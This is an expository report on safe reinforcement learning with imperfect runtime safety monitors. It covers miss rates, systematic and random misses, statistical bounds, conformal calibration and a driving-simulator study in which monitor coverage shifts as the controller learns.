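# Safe reinforcement learning with a safety monitor that misses violations

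## The problem: a learning controller and a monitor that misses some unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a game character, by trying actions and adjusting towards those that turn out well. The program makes errors as it learns, and in some settings those errors can break hardware or injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) states the subfield's goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment.

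A common safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs alongside the learning program and labels the current state or the proposed action safe or unsafe. The label can trigger a penalty, block the action, or hand control to something more cautious, and all of these depend on the label being right. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) observed that existing methods treat the constraints as fixed and need them to be specified correctly. They asked what happens when the constraints are imperfect, so that the monitor reports "safe" in an unsafe state. They proposed a safety estimator, a model that learns alongside the controller to predict the unsafe states the monitor misses. Whether such a model helps depends a good deal on which states the monitor misses and why.

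### How a controller learns

Ro and colleagues test their idea on an inverted pendulum, a bar that stands on a pivot and falls unless something keeps pushing it back. The bar's *state* at each moment is its angle from upright and its angular velocity. An *action* is a push to the left or to the right. After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the designer chooses, such as 1 for every time step in which the bar is still up. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. We call the policy being learned the *controller*.

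The controller's objective is a high *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

Many methods keep a running estimate Q(s,a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and correct it after every step. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the Bellman update, in the form that the Q-learning algorithm uses, is

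$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which uses the reward just received and the best estimate available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the better-informed one. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 6 and γ is 0.9. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so with α = 0.5 the old estimate moves halfway, to 5.2. Over many steps, these updates spread the effect of an outcome back to the states that led to it. A fall therefore lowers the value of the pushes that preceded it, but only if some number in the update marks the fall as bad.

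### Putting safety into the problem

The standard formalism keeps that number separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process, which Altman introduced in 1999, adds a cost function c and a limit d:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d. In the simplest case, the cost c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere.

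This constraint holds on average, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail occasionally. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. One of their examples is a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can do irreversible damage. Hard constraints like this are difficult for a learner to respect, and designers often enforce them with an external mechanism. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue that the averaged constraint also doesn't show whether the present action is pushing the system towards danger, and that as violations become rare, the cost signal becomes too sparse to learn much from.

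The formula also takes c as given. If a monitor supplies it, the learner works with a recorded cost, which is 1 when the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. Leave false alarms aside and let β(s) be the probability that the monitor misses an unsafe state s. The expected recorded cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(1-\beta(s_t)\big)\, c(s_t)\Big],$$

which can never exceed the true cost and will often fall short of it. Take a controller with a true cost of 10 against a limit of 8. If the monitor misses 30% of unsafe states, evenly across all of them, the recorded cost is 7 and the controller appears to comply. Misses spread that evenly would be easy to live with, since lowering the limit to 5.6 would correct for them. The trouble comes where β(s) = 1. There the recorded cost of an unsafe state is zero, so nothing in the constraint keeps the controller out, and if the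 reward happens to be higher there, the objective draws it in.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

| | Monitor reports "safe" | Monitor reports "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| **State or action is safe** | Correct pass: learning continues undisturbed | False alarm (false positive): the learner loses a harmless option |
| **State or action is unsafe** | Miss (false negative): the danger continues, and the learner records it as safe | Detection: the learner gets a correct warning, though not always in time |

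When the monitor compares a measurement with a threshold, a stricter threshold removes misses but can add many false alarms. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying objects past a charged battery, where the hazard is a conductive object coming close to both terminals at once. A rule that keeps the object away from each terminal separately would have rejected 10.9% of the arm's steps at a margin of 20 mm and 41.9% at 40 mm. A rule written for the two-terminal hazard would have rejected 0.2% and 3.7% at the same margins.

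An operator may know a monitor's false-alarm rate quite well and still have no idea of its miss rate. Each false alarm triggers an intervention, and someone can check whether it was justified. A miss leaves no record in the monitor's log, so operators discover it only if harm follows or a second source of information contradicts the monitor's verdict.

### Violations, unrecoverable states and hidden unsafe states

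To fill in the table, we have to decide what "unsafe" means. A *violation* is an actual breach of the safety requirement, such as the bar falling or the car hitting something, whether or not the monitor registers it. A state is *unrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a car so close to an obstacle that it will hit it even under maximum braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) defines such states formally and counts both them and violations as unsafe.

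A toy spaceship in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the problem. State 5 is the crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, the right actions can keep the ship from ever crashing. In state 4, the ship has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. The set {1, 2, 3} is the *viability kernel*, the largest set in which a suitable controller can stay safe forever. A monitor that checks only for state 5 treats state 4 as safe and raises an alarm only once the ship has crashed. This is why *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls it insufficient to keep a controller outside the failure set step by step, since doing so can become impossible.

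Hao and colleagues make a related distinction that depends on the policy. Their feasible set contains the states from which the *current* policy stays safe forever. A better controller might still stay safe from some states outside this set, and there are presumably many such states early in training. No controller could stay safe from an unrecoverable state.

Ro and colleagues use the term *hidden unsafe states* for unsafe states that the monitor's constraints miss. It makes sense to include unrecoverable states, because a constraint written to describe violations tends to leave out the states just before a violation.

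### The pendulum, worked through

The pendulum shows how a reasonable-looking monitor can miss such states. In Ro and colleagues' version, the bar is 1 m long and has a mass of 2 kg, and the controller pushes it to one side or the other with a force of 2 N. The pendulum calculations here and below are this report's, not theirs, and assume a uniform bar that pivots at its foot and is pushed horizontally at the top.

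Gravity turns the bar outward with a torque of 9.8 sin θ newton-metres, where θ is the angle from upright in radians. A full inward push supplies about 2 newton-metres against it. The bar's moment of inertia about its foot is one third of mass times length squared, or 0.667 kg m². Dividing torque by inertia, and replacing sin θ by θ for small angles, gives the angular acceleration under a full inward push:

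$$\ddot\theta = 14.7\,\theta - 3 = 14.7\,(\theta - 0.204).$$

For a bar at rest, then, the push beats gravity up to 0.204 rad (11.7 degrees) and loses beyond that. A moving bar needs one more step. Write ω for the angular velocity, note that 3.83 is the square root of 14.7, and define z = θ + ω/3.83. Differentiating z and substituting the equation above gives

$$\dot z = 3.83\,(z - 0.204).$$

The bar is recoverable in the outward direction only while z = θ + ω/3.83 stays below about 0.204 rad. A full inward push shrinks z below this threshold, but above it z grows exponentially even under a full push, and faster under any weaker one.

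Suppose a monitor reads only the angle and raises its alarm at 0.204 rad, the correct limit for a bar at rest. A bar at 5 degrees (0.087 rad) moving outward at 0.6 rad/s is well below that limit, but its z is 0.087 + 0.157 = 0.244, so it can no longer be recovered. Even if the controller pushes inward at full force from that instant, the bar reaches the monitor's limit about a quarter of a second later, still moving outward at 0.4 rad/s, and only then does the alarm sound. The monitor also raises false alarms. For example, a bar at 13 degrees swinging back inward at 0.5 rad/s sets off the alarm, even though its z is about 0.10 and it is comfortably recoverable.

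The bar can also quickly become unrecoverable from states near the boundary. At 5 degrees and 0.3 rad/s outward, z is 0.166 and the bar is still recoverable. A push in the wrong direction lasting less than 0.03 seconds takes z past the boundary at 0.204. A controller that is still exploring will make that push fairly often.

### Why constraints are incomplete

Runtime monitors come from dependability engineering. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes how domain experts in that field derive safety properties from an analysis of the whole system. According to the paper, this approach is effective when engineers can measure the states of the system and its environment, and can identify and formalise the hazards. Reinforcement learning is attractive mostly where those conditions may not hold.

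The simplest failure is a wrong threshold. If the pendulum's alarm is set at 0.25 rad, it misses a motionless bar at 0.22 rad that is certain to fall. Such errors are hard to rule out because writing down the cost function and its limit requires anticipating every unsafe behaviour (Low and Kumar, 2025, *TraCeS*). *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the constraint as something to learn from the start. The monitor may also fail to cover a hazard at all. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that most runtime filters assume the relevant hazards are already known, which is a poor assumption in a home full of unfamiliar objects.

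A threshold that is correct when designed can also become wrong later. Ro and colleagues name damage to the system and unexpected changes in the environment as causes of misses. In the pendulum example, the limit of 0.204 is twice the pushing force divided by the bar's weight. If a damaged motor delivers 1 N instead of 2, or if the bar's mass doubles, the limit halves to 0.102. A monitor that reads both angle and velocity, and was complete before the change, now wrongly passes every state with z between 0.102 and 0.204, even though its code and sensors are unchanged. *LBA-CBF* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, lists payload, contact, terrain friction and aerodynamic load as causes of such shifts in a robot's dynamics, and treats the current regime as something the robot cannot observe directly.

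The angle-only monitor fails because it can't sense how fast the bar is moving, and a better threshold doesn't fix this. An upright bar moving at 0.8 rad/s has a z of 0.209 and is lost, so a monitor that reads only the angle would have to raise its alarm at every angle, including zero, to avoid missing any unsafe states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) formalizes the difference between perfect and imperfect perception for shields, which are components that restrict the controller to acceptable actions. A shield with perfect perception maps each true state to a set of permitted actions, while a real shield has only the history of past actions and observations. In a case study, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found that a shield that allows for perception errors can lower the probability of reaching unsafe states, compared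 with shields built on the assumption of perfect perception.

Monitors that predict inherit the errors of their model. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) warns that errors in a learned model can lead an agent to classify unsafe states as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) traces failures of learned filters to unfamiliar sensor input, misspecified dynamics and badly learned safety values. Hand-written models can also be wrong. The pendulum formula above replaced sin θ by θ and ignored the slight loss of leverage as the bar tilts; without those simplifications, the limit for a bar at rest is 0.201 rad, not 0.204. A monitor using the simplified formula would pass a motionless bar at 0.203 rad, even though the bar would fall. The gap is small enough to ignore on a pendulum, but the monitor would miss unsafe states in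 it every time.

### Random and systematic misses

Whether a miss recurs probably matters more to a learner than what caused it. A *random miss* is one that could as easily have been a detection, such as a miss caused by noise in an angle sensor near the threshold. If the monitor misses a given unsafe state 30% of the time, independently on each visit, the chance of missing it on five visits in a row is 0.3 to the fifth power, about 0.24%. The learner receives conflicting labels for the state, but most are "unsafe", so averaging them will identify the state as unsafe.

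A *systematic miss* happens every time the controller visits a particular region of states. For example, the monitor never raises an alarm when the bar is at 5 degrees and rotating at 0.6 rad/s. Every label for that state is wrong in the same way, so more data from the same monitor only makes a learner more confident in the error. Misses on hidden unsafe states are systematic by definition, because the constraint does not cover those states.

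In the battery simulation, Cao and colleagues found that contact-based monitoring misses most hazards that arise while there is still a gap between the carried object and the terminals. A monitor that relies on contact cannot detect a hazard until the gap closes, however many times the run is repeated. They also found that a correlated error in the estimated size of the object did more damage than larger, independent errors in the positions of the terminals. All of these errors were persistent, so the comparison is only an analogy to random and systematic misses, but it suggests that correlated errors are worse than their size implies.

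The damage from a systematic miss also spreads backwards. Hao and colleagues define a risk function F that obeys a recursion much like the Bellman update:

$$F(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,\big(1-u(s)\big)\,F(s'),$$

for a system without randomness, where u(s) measures how unsafe the state is and s′ is the next state under the current policy. If u is simply 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere, F equals γ to the power of the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.9, a state five steps before a fall has a risk of 0.59. Suppose now that the monitor supplies u, and that it systematically misses this violation. If no later alarm follows, F is zero at the violation and zero at all the states leading up to it. The learner has lost the label for one state and, with it, the warning for the whole approach.

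An average miss rate does not distinguish random misses from systematic ones. A monitor that misses a random tenth of all visits to unsafe states can have the same average as one that always misses a particular tenth of those states, but repeated visits to a state improve the chance of detecting it only with the first monitor. The average can also change. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) raises the possibility that further learning by the monitored component lowers an error checker's coverage, which is the share of hazardous situations it detects and averts.

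### What the task trades

Training a controller under such a monitor involves trade-offs between violations during training, learning speed (how much experience the controller needs to reach a given level) and final performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims primarily to minimise failures while the agent learns, instead of enforcing safety only once it has converged. At the extreme, a monitor that blocked every push would stop the controller from causing any violations but also from learning anything.

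How much reward an agent gives up for safety is an empirical question. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) scores an agent separately on lost reward and on constraint violations, and its analysis suggests that a stringent constraint reduces violations but can increase the loss of reward. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), agents with a shield performed at least as well as agents without one in every scenario, and in most cases learned better. However, those shields had an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and the paper identifies the need for such a model as the method's main downside. The result may not hold for a monitor that misses some unsafe states.

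An incomplete monitor also makes experiments harder to score. If an experiment counts violations by counting alarms, a controller that drifts into the region the monitor misses will appear to have become safer, and may well earn more reward too. The experiment therefore needs a count of violations that doesn't depend on the monitor. A simulator can provide one without extra equipment, while a physical robot may need a second sensor or a person watching.

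## Measuring what the monitor misses, and measuring again as the controller learns

A monitor's miss rate is the share of unsafe situations in which it raises no alarm. Computing it requires the total number of unsafe situations, which the alarm log does not contain. Suppose a monitor raises 2,000 alarms during a million steps of training, and engineers check them all and find 1,500 justified. The monitor missed 1% of the unsafe steps if there were 1,515 in total and 90% if there were 15,000, but the log would be the same in both cases.

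Formal guarantees can limit a monitor's alarms without limiting what it misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any such guarantee. Some monitors check a *certificate*, a function of the state that bounds the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, provided the function meets certain conditions. The monitor raises an alarm when the data suggest that the function doesn't meet them. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees that such a monitor's false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, but leaves its accuracy to be tested by experiment. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) derives an upper limit on how often alarms should occur if the certificate is valid, and notes that staying under this limit does not by itself establish that the certificate is valid.

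### Staging hazards

To measure the monitor's miss rate, testers have to identify unsafe situations without relying on the monitor. The most direct way is to put the system into states they know are unsafe, usually in a simulator, and count how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm.

Suppose the monitor detects all 300 of 300 staged hazards. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at p = 0.00994, so any miss rate above about 1% would have produced at least one miss with 95% probability or more. In general, n detections without a miss give a 95% upper bound of

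$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*SMARLA* (2023), a monitor that predicts safety violations by reinforcement-learning agents, provides counts for the formula. Its evaluation labelled each test episode by whether a violation occurred, regardless of what the monitor had predicted. The monitor predicted 99 of 99 violations in Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, and 132 of 132 in Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. These results are still compatible with miss rates of up to 3.0% and 2.2%, respectively. In a highway driving task, the monitor predicted 40 of 59 violations, a miss rate of 32% with an upper bound of about 44%.

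The staged hazards can easily fail to be independent. If testers produced the 300 hazards by repeating ten situations thirty times each with trivial changes, the evidence is closer to ten trials, and ten detections out of ten only bound the miss rate at 26%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of hazards that the testers staged. To test the pendulum monitor that reads only the angle, they might stage 300 falls by tilting a motionless bar slightly past 0.204 rad and letting go. The monitor would detect all 300, and the testers would report a miss rate below 1%. But the monitor does not flag a bar moving outward through 5 degrees at 0.6 rad/s. If the controller mostly causes hazards by swinging the bar too fast, the monitor will miss most of them at the moment they become unrecoverable, and the test would not have revealed this.

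### Auditing the steps without an alarm

An audit avoids this problem by sampling from what the controller did. Engineers draw a random sample of silent steps, those at which the monitor raised no alarm, and check each one with a second sensor, a more detailed simulation or a human reviewer.

Misses are hard to measure because unsafe steps are rare among silent ones, those where the monitor raised no alarm. In the example above, 998,000 steps were silent. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of them and find nothing wrong. By the same formula, up to 0.3% of silent steps could still be unsafe, which is almost 3,000 steps. With 1,500 confirmed detections, the miss rate could then be as high as 67%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the auditors would have to show that there are fewer than 16 misses among the 998,000 steps, which would mean checking about 170,000 without finding any. They can do better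 by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as the last second before each crash, and giving each finding less weight in proportion to how heavily they sampled there. This only helps if they guess correctly where the misses are.

Auditors also need better information than the monitor had. A person who looks at single frames of the pendulum can't see its velocity either, so they would also judge the same bar safe at 5 degrees.

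Terrosi and colleagues used a third option, available in simulation, for their driving experiment. They ran the controller without the monitor until the vehicle crashed, then replayed the same run with the monitor on. Each crash is a hazard the monitor should avert, and the replay shows whether it does. This method needs a simulator that can reproduce a run exactly, but testers don't have to guess which hazards to stage, because they use the crashes the controller causes.

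### One miss per step, or one per hazard

A monitor's miss rate per step can be a badly misleading guide to how often it misses a whole *hazard*, meaning a situation that ends in a violation if the monitor does nothing. Suppose a hazard lasts five steps and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe steps. If its misses are independent across steps, it misses the entire hazard with probability 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. If it instead detects a given hazard at every step or at none, the probability is 1 in 100.

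Most real monitors probably have a mix of independent and systematic misses, and even a small share of systematic ones largely determines how often a whole hazard goes undetected. Suppose one hazard in 1,000 is of a kind the monitor never detects, its other misses are independent, and its overall miss rate is still 1% per step. Only a tenth of the missed steps are systematic, but the chance of missing a whole hazard is about 1 in 1,000, ten million times the figure for independent misses. Testers should therefore count hazards rather than steps, because a step count makes the test record look longer than it is and hides the most important distinction, whether misses are independent or systematic.

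Detection in the fifth step may also come too late to help. Coverage accounts for this because it counts only the hazards that the monitor averts. It therefore also reflects failures of whatever the alarm triggers. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated a drone crossing a road. When the drone started planning an emergency landing only after its vision failed, it had to land in the unsafe strip it was trying to cross. A better alarm would not have prevented this, because the drone needed a feasible landing plan before the fault.

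If misses are random, a miss rate per hazard can be converted into a risk over a period of operation. A controller that runs into 50 hazards during training, with a 1% chance of a miss each time, has a 39% chance of at least one miss. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a fuller version of this reasoning by Kaczmarek, who models the monitor as a random sensor with measured miss rates, false-alarm rates and alarm delays. Kaczmarek uses these measurements to derive a bound on the risk of failure over a finite horizon. The paper calls this the strongest existing guarantee for an imperfect monitor, but notes that it holds only if the monitor's errors are random and someone can characterise them.

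The paper is about an attacker who corrupts the monitor's inputs so that two different trajectories produce identical measurements. The monitor must then give both the same verdict, and no error rate describes the outcome. The angle-only pendulum monitor has a similar problem without an attacker, because a resting bar and a moving one at the same angle give it the same reading. When misses are systematic like this, the measured rate reflects how often the controller visits the region where they occur, so it is a poor measure of the monitor itself.

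### Setting the threshold from recorded hazards

The tests so far have tried to bound the miss rate of a fixed monitor. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead use recorded hazards to set the monitor's threshold, and ask whether 30 of them can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. Thirty are too few for a fixed monitor. Even if it detects all 30, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, and lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 detections out of 59.

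Their method starts with any predictor that gives each situation a safety score, with lower scores for more dangerous situations. In their driving example the score is, roughly, the predicted distance to the nearest car. The designer collects M situations that did turn out to be unsafe and notes the score that the predictor gave each one in advance. When a new situation arises, the monitor counts how many of the recorded hazards have a lower score, calls this number k, and computes

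$$q = \frac{k+1}{M+1}.$$

(The full algorithm breaks ties at random.) It raises an alarm if q is at most 1 − ε, for an ε that the designer chooses. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With M = 30 and a target of 5%, ε is 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018. The rule then raises an alarm unless the new situation scores safer than all 30 recorded hazards. If the new situation is a hazard of the same sort as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores safest and raises no alarm is 1/31, or 3.2%. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor gives safe and unsafe situations similar scores, which causes more false alarms.

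Having too few recorded hazards has the same effect. With 19 or fewer, the method can meet a 5% miss-rate target only by raising an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule, not just theirs, that relies only on the ranking and keeps its miss rate below ε with M recorded hazards must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (1 + M)ε of safe situations. With ten hazards and a 1% target, that means false alarms in at least 89% of safe situations.

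Thirty hazards are enough here, though they weren't before, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of 30 hazards that the designer might have collected. For any one set, the chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 5% of hazards is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. A designer who wants assurance about the particular monitor on the robot needs more data. Luo and colleagues estimate that the number of hazards needed is on the order of 1/ε², and their formula gives about 600 for ε = 5% at 95% confidence. That figure comes from a general-purpose inequality, though, and 59 hazards are enough for a fixed monitor that misses none of them.

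The guarantee also applies to each situation separately, so misses can still cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet. A learning controller is more like the company, since it can return to the same region of states thousands of times, and a threshold that fails there once is likely to fail there again.

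In experiments on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the method kept the miss rate under the bound at ε = 0.05, with very few false alarms. Misses were not highly correlated in the two driving datasets examined. But these are recordings of human traffic, which does not change its behaviour in response to a reward.

That difference matters because the method's one assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the recorded hazards and the new one is equally likely. Hazards from last week's controller and a hazard from today's are generally not exchangeable. Luo and colleagues reply that a designer can collect a new set after a shift, since most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. That is easy with a driving dataset, but collecting 50 new hazards on a physical robot after every policy update could do more harm than the monitor prevents.

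*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting the threshold in response to recent errors, so its guarantee needs no assumption about the data at run time. The adjustment makes the monitor more conservative, and the paper offsets this by continuing to train the predictor. However, adaptive methods like this work only if their errors can be observed, and when a monitor intervenes on an alarm, it is usually impossible to see whether the alarm was right.

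### A bound with a term for the controller

Sinha and colleagues include the effect of a change in behaviour in their bound on the probability of a violation. Their system steers using a learned vision component, and a monitor is meant to detect when the vision error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a model of the dynamics and replans at every step. At each step, the controller also keeps a fallback plan for reaching a safe place without vision, such as a patch of ground to land on. If the monitor detects the first vision fault in time, the fallback keeps the system safe, so the probability of a violation is no higher than the probability of a missed fault.

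They calibrate the monitor with a conformal method similar to the one above, but use only the first fault in each run. Successive steps of a run are highly correlated, and this choice makes each run a single independent data point. For a risk tolerance δ and M recorded faults, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{missed fault}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{M+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

P is the distribution of situations at the first fault during calibration and P′ the one during deployment, when the monitor has not already triggered the fallback. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and P′ give to the same event. If the first two terms add up to 5% and the distance is 0.2, the bound rises to 25%.

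The controller helps determine both distributions. One that takes corners faster will meet its faults in different states, with different readings. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the distance between the distributions tightly without further assumptions. They make it zero by collecting the calibration runs with the same controller they will deploy, under a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers the fallback at every real fault, and by assuming that the environment stays the same. The supervisor also keeps the calibration runs safe. If the controller is still learning, each new version needs its own calibration runs.

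### Monitors with a model of the system

A designer who has a probabilistic model of the system can sometimes prove that a monitor misses nothing, in a restricted sense. A *hidden Markov model* describes a system that moves at random between states the monitor cannot see and produces an observation in each. The monitor receives the sequence of observations, called a trace. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) calls a trace unsafe if the probability that the system is now in a dangerous state, given that trace, exceeds a threshold. A missed alarm is an unsafe trace on which the monitor raises no alarm.

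Their toy example is a car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. The probability that the car is off the road is 1/10 after the readings "dry, icy" and 13/22, or about 59%, after "dry, icy, icy". If the alarm threshold is a 25% probability of being off the road and traces have at most three readings, a monitor that raises its alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct.

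To check a larger monitor, van der Maas and Junges search exhaustively for a trace that it misclassifies. If the search finds none, the monitor has no missed alarms up to the chosen length. They prove that the problem is coNP-hard, so probably no method is efficient in the worst case. Their prototype still produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² traces, for models with thousands of states.

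This claim is stronger than any test can support, but it assumes that the model is right and doesn't cover longer traces. A monitor without missed alarms can still miss hazards. In the toy example, the correct monitor does nothing after "dry, icy", when one car in ten has already left the road. The proof shows that the monitor makes the best use of its sensor at the given threshold, but with a poor sensor it still misses real hazards.

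A model of the system also includes the controller, so it can go out of date as the controller learns. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) leaves some choices in the model open, without probabilities, and computes the highest risk that any way of making those choices could produce. Its example is an aircraft that has to judge from imprecise readings whether a maintenance vehicle is about to cross the runway. A designer could treat the controller's choices in the same way, and the risk estimate would then remain valid through every policy update. This would presumably cause many false alarms, because the worst possible controller is much worse than the one in use.

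Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, address the case where the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. They learn an interval for each one from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows. Transitions that the simulator rarely visits keep wide intervals, so the monitor errs towards raising an alarm where it has little data. If the true system is one of the models within the intervals, the monitor is *cautious*, meaning that it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations and the true probabilities.

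In a benchmark in which one robot observes another, a standard model that learned a single value for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. On nearly all the benchmarks, the interval monitor missed fewer unsafe traces than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which Skurka and colleagues hid some of the system's variables from the learner. The guarantee does not apply there, and the interval monitor sometimes missed more unsafe traces than the ideal one. As with the angle-only pendulum monitor, more data cannot make up for a missing variable. On the largest benchmarks, every learned monitor was far from the ideal.

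### Why coverage depends on the controller

A single coverage figure that stays the same as the controller improves would reduce the testing an operator has to do. Suppose an operator needs to show fewer than one crash per million kilometres. Direct testing would take about 3 million kilometres without a crash, by the same formula as before. If coverage is a fixed property of the monitor, the operator can test the controller and the monitor separately. Driving 30,000 kilometres without a hazard shows that the controller creates fewer than one per 10,000 kilometres, and catching all of 300 staged hazards shows that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one crash per million kilometres. After the controller is updated, only the 30,000 kilometres of driving need repeating.

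Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory. Sort hazards into kinds, and let the controller create hazards of kind k at a rate h_k per kilometre, of which the monitor averts a share c_k. Coverage is then

$$\mathrm{COV} = \frac{\sum_k h_k c_k}{\sum_k h_k},$$

an average over the hazards that this particular controller creates. The monitor determines each c_k, but the weights come from the controller. When the controller learns, the weights change, and coverage changes with them even if nobody touches the monitor.

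The rate of crashes with the monitor active is the sum of h_k(1 − c_k). If the controller reduces every kind of hazard, this sum falls, whatever happens to coverage. If the controller learns to avoid most of the hazards the monitor is good at handling, coverage will be low, but the controller will still be safer than before. An improved controller can crash more often with the same monitor only if some kind of hazard that the monitor handles badly has become more frequent.

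### The driving experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a neural network to drive, and saved it at five points during training, called checkpoints C1 to C5. The monitor was a conventional program without machine learning. It used a LiDAR, a laser range sensor that the controller did not share, to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it braked when the distance became too short.

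All five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each starting point had a route through 15 randomly chosen locations. The basic traffic level, h0, had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles, and h3 doubled both.

Each run without the monitor continued until the car crashed or arrived. The replay then repeated the recorded actions and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Terrosi and colleagues based this interval on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect the hazard and the braking distance. They counted any earlier alarm as false and did not let it affect the car, because it might have slowed the car enough to prevent the crash they wanted to study.

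Training improved the controller, but not steadily, since C3 was worse than C2. The important comparison is between C2 and C5, the two best.

| Traffic level | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 (basic) | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.1200 → 0.1247 |
| h1 (pedestrians doubled) | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.1296 → 0.1472 |
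| h2 (vehicles doubled) | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.1725 → 0.2040 |
| h3 (both doubled) | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.1924 → 0.2200 |

At every level, C5 crashes less often than C2 when neither has the monitor, but more often when both do. The difference is clearest at h2, where C5 crashes 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it.

Two kinds of hazard are enough to reproduce the h2 figures. If, for illustration, the monitor averts 90% of easy hazards and 30% of hard ones, C2's figures correspond to 0.52 easy and 0.17 hard hazards per kilometre, and C5's to about 0.26 of each. On these assumptions, the extra training halved the easy hazards, most of which the monitor already averted, and made the hard ones about 50% more common.

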